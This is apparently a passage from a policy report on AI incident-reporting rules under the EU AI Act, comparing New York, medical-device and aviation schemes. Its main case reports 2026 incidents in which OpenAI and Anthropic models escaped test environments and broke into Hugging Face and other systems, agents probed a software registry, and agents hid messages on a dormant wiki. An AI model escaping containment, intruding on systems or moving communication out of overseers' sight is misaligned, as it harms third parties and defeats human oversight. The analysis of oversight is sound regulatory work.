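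*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Only 7% of the events arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as events caused by the device itself. The sample contains only events that someone noticed and reported, so the true proportions may differ. The result still supports including questions about use in any report form. For the CV-ranking tool, the form should include a question about how far down the list recruiters read.

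Incident reports can arrive late even when there is a deadline. In a 2025 study in the *BMJ*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports on medical devices of all kinds from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event, and 9% took more than six months. Roughly 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could check whether they were late.

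### What public incident databases can show

Public databases of AI failures rely largely on news coverage. Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles and adds AI-generated summaries.

These databases show what kinds of failure have already happened. The company behind the CV-ranking tool could search them for recruitment cases, add the causes to its risk register and turn two or three of the cases into exercises. The databases cannot show how often AI systems fail, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many failures the press never reports. Entries may also rise only because the press has become more interested. The renamed field harmed a few applicants at each of many employers, so the press might never have reported it.

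Even counting incidents is difficult. The OECD monitor has at least three entries arising from the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. The earliest, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names one victim and reports that nobody stole customer data. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four platforms and the theft of unspecified data. In August, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) covered the company's two-week pause in development and testing. A researcher who counted entries would count the escape at least three times, and one who read only the first entry would underestimate its extent.

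*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the purpose of a reporting system as one of seven design choices. The purpose affects what information the system needs. A newspaper story can be enough for a database meant to inform the public, but an authority that wants to prevent the next failure needs logs and information about the cause, which usually only the company has.

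### The first prominent case under the AI Act

OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Euronext reported that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public.

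The relevant duty was in Article 55, not Article 73. Article 55 applies to providers of highly capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The only time limit is "without undue delay".

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds more precise deadlines. According to act legal's summary, signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse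 the root cause and include any related patterns found in monitoring, such as near misses. The CV-ranking company could use this timetable for its follow-up reports under Article 73.

### Was the incident reportable?

Whether OpenAI had to report the event depends on whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested and whether the event was serious enough. Both points are disputed.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an internal model it had never released. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, similarly thinks that the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a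 bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments from Euronews.

But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, noted that OpenAI was already selling one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties under Article 55 whatever the status of the other model. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) called it unclear how this applies once a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

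That position is sensible as policy, but the Act's text supports it less clearly. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and an escape is neither in any ordinary sense. The uncertainty predates this case. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that companies use only internally, along with the objections to them.

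The second dispute is over whether the breach meets the threshold for a serious incident. Article 3(49) requires one of four kinds of harm, and unauthorised access to a company's servers is not one of them. Nobody died, and the disruption does not appear to have been irreversible. The definition also refers to a malfunction of an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models. However, a breach can harm property or people's rights, and the code of practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. The code cannot widen the Act's definition, but a company that has signed the code would find it awkward to argue that such a breach does not count.

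The argument that the incident had to be reported is stronger overall, mainly because a released model was involved. OpenAI's decision to report it is weak evidence of a duty to do so, since a cautious company may report when it doesn't have to. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be. If an escape involved only unreleased models, the trade association's argument would no longer support a duty to report.

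Whether OpenAI's other incidents had to be reported depends on the reporting threshold. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

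In another case, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages for two months. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed receiving an incident report about it, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Neither account gives a filing date that would resolve the conflict. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) accepts that there was a report but doubts that a wiki full of messages between agents meets the Act's definition of a serious incident.

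### The Commission's questions

According to Tech Policy Press, Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face incident happened in the last weeks before that date.

The Commission first used its new powers later that August to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

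By October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the Commission's page for the panel.

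According to Uuk's summary of reporting from November, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company could not answer most of these questions if its only remaining evidence of an incident was a press statement and a repaired server.

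The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the reporting dispute would matter less, because the Commission could pursue the companies for poor risk assessment even if they owed no incident report. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

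### Which design features go with better results

None of this evidence is experimental, so it can show that a feature is associated with better results but not that it causes them. Some of the comparisons are still informative.

**Clear scope** lets outsiders see who has failed to comply. In New York, the students found no audit report for 373 of the 391 employers, and nobody could say how many of those employers needed one. A public register of employers that use hiring tools would have answered much of that question. The uncertain threshold in Article 3(49) causes a similar problem for incident reports. An authority that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or whether companies read the definition narrowly.

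Finding the cause of a problem depends on access to the system. More than a third of the reports in the study by Handley and colleagues could not establish whether AI was involved. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* credits voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face incident with identifying concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. The EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of such an incident. The Dutch auditors, by contrast, had access to the models they examined and could trace weaknesses to contracts and access rights.

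Active enforcers find problems that complaints miss. The clearest evidence comes from New York, where one check of 32 companies found one case and a more thorough one, of the same companies under the same law, found 17. Staff numbers therefore matter. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people. The Office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn of incidents that a company prefers to keep quiet.

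**Feedback** gives people a reason to report. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia about reporting hospital incidents. The barrier both groups mentioned most often was never hearing what happened to their reports (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). The survey measured opinions, so it does not prove that feedback would increase reporting. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) concludes from other research that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective action.

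Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, publishes lessons in a monthly bulletin and warns those who can fix a hazard. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. People report mistakes in large numbers on these terms, although nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

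Article 73 does not require the authority to tell the provider or the employer what it learned from similar reports. If an employer reports an odd ranking, the CV-ranking company could still tell it the cause and the fix within two weeks. The company could also send all 120 employers a short summary every quarter.

### How far these cases apply to high-risk systems

Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that its rules for high-risk systems differ from all of these. New York's law requires one calculation a year and sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation. The Act regulates the provider's data, testing, monitoring and repairs, and its fines are far higher. It also gives an authority access to documentation and data, which the students in New York did not have. A provider of a CV-ranking tool cannot avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that recruiters make the final decision, because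 the tool profiles applicants.

The dispute over testing will also rarely matter for such a hiring tool, because it is on the market and employers use it on real applicants. Hospitals differ from personnel departments, and American device rules differ from European ones.

In some ways, though, the EU regime looks weaker. New York requires an outside auditor, while the provider of the CV-ranking tool does its own assessment. Other Annex III providers may still decide that their systems pose no significant risk, much as New York employers decide that the law does not cover them, although the Act requires the providers to document and register that decision. The EU database will list the CV-ranking tool but not the private employers that use it, so researchers could not easily repeat the New York study in the EU.

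Harm from medical devices is also easier to detect than harm from hiring systems, because an injured patient usually sees a doctor, while a rejected applicant learns only that they were rejected. If few useful reports arrive about AI in medicine, where staff have reported incidents for decades, authorities should not expect employers to notice indirect discrimination without help.

The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. From 2028, authorities could test whether the article achieves this by recording whether they first learned of each serious incident from the provider, an employer, an applicant or the press. They would also need to inspect some systems they had received no reports about, as the Comptroller's auditors did in New York, to find out how many incidents went unreported.
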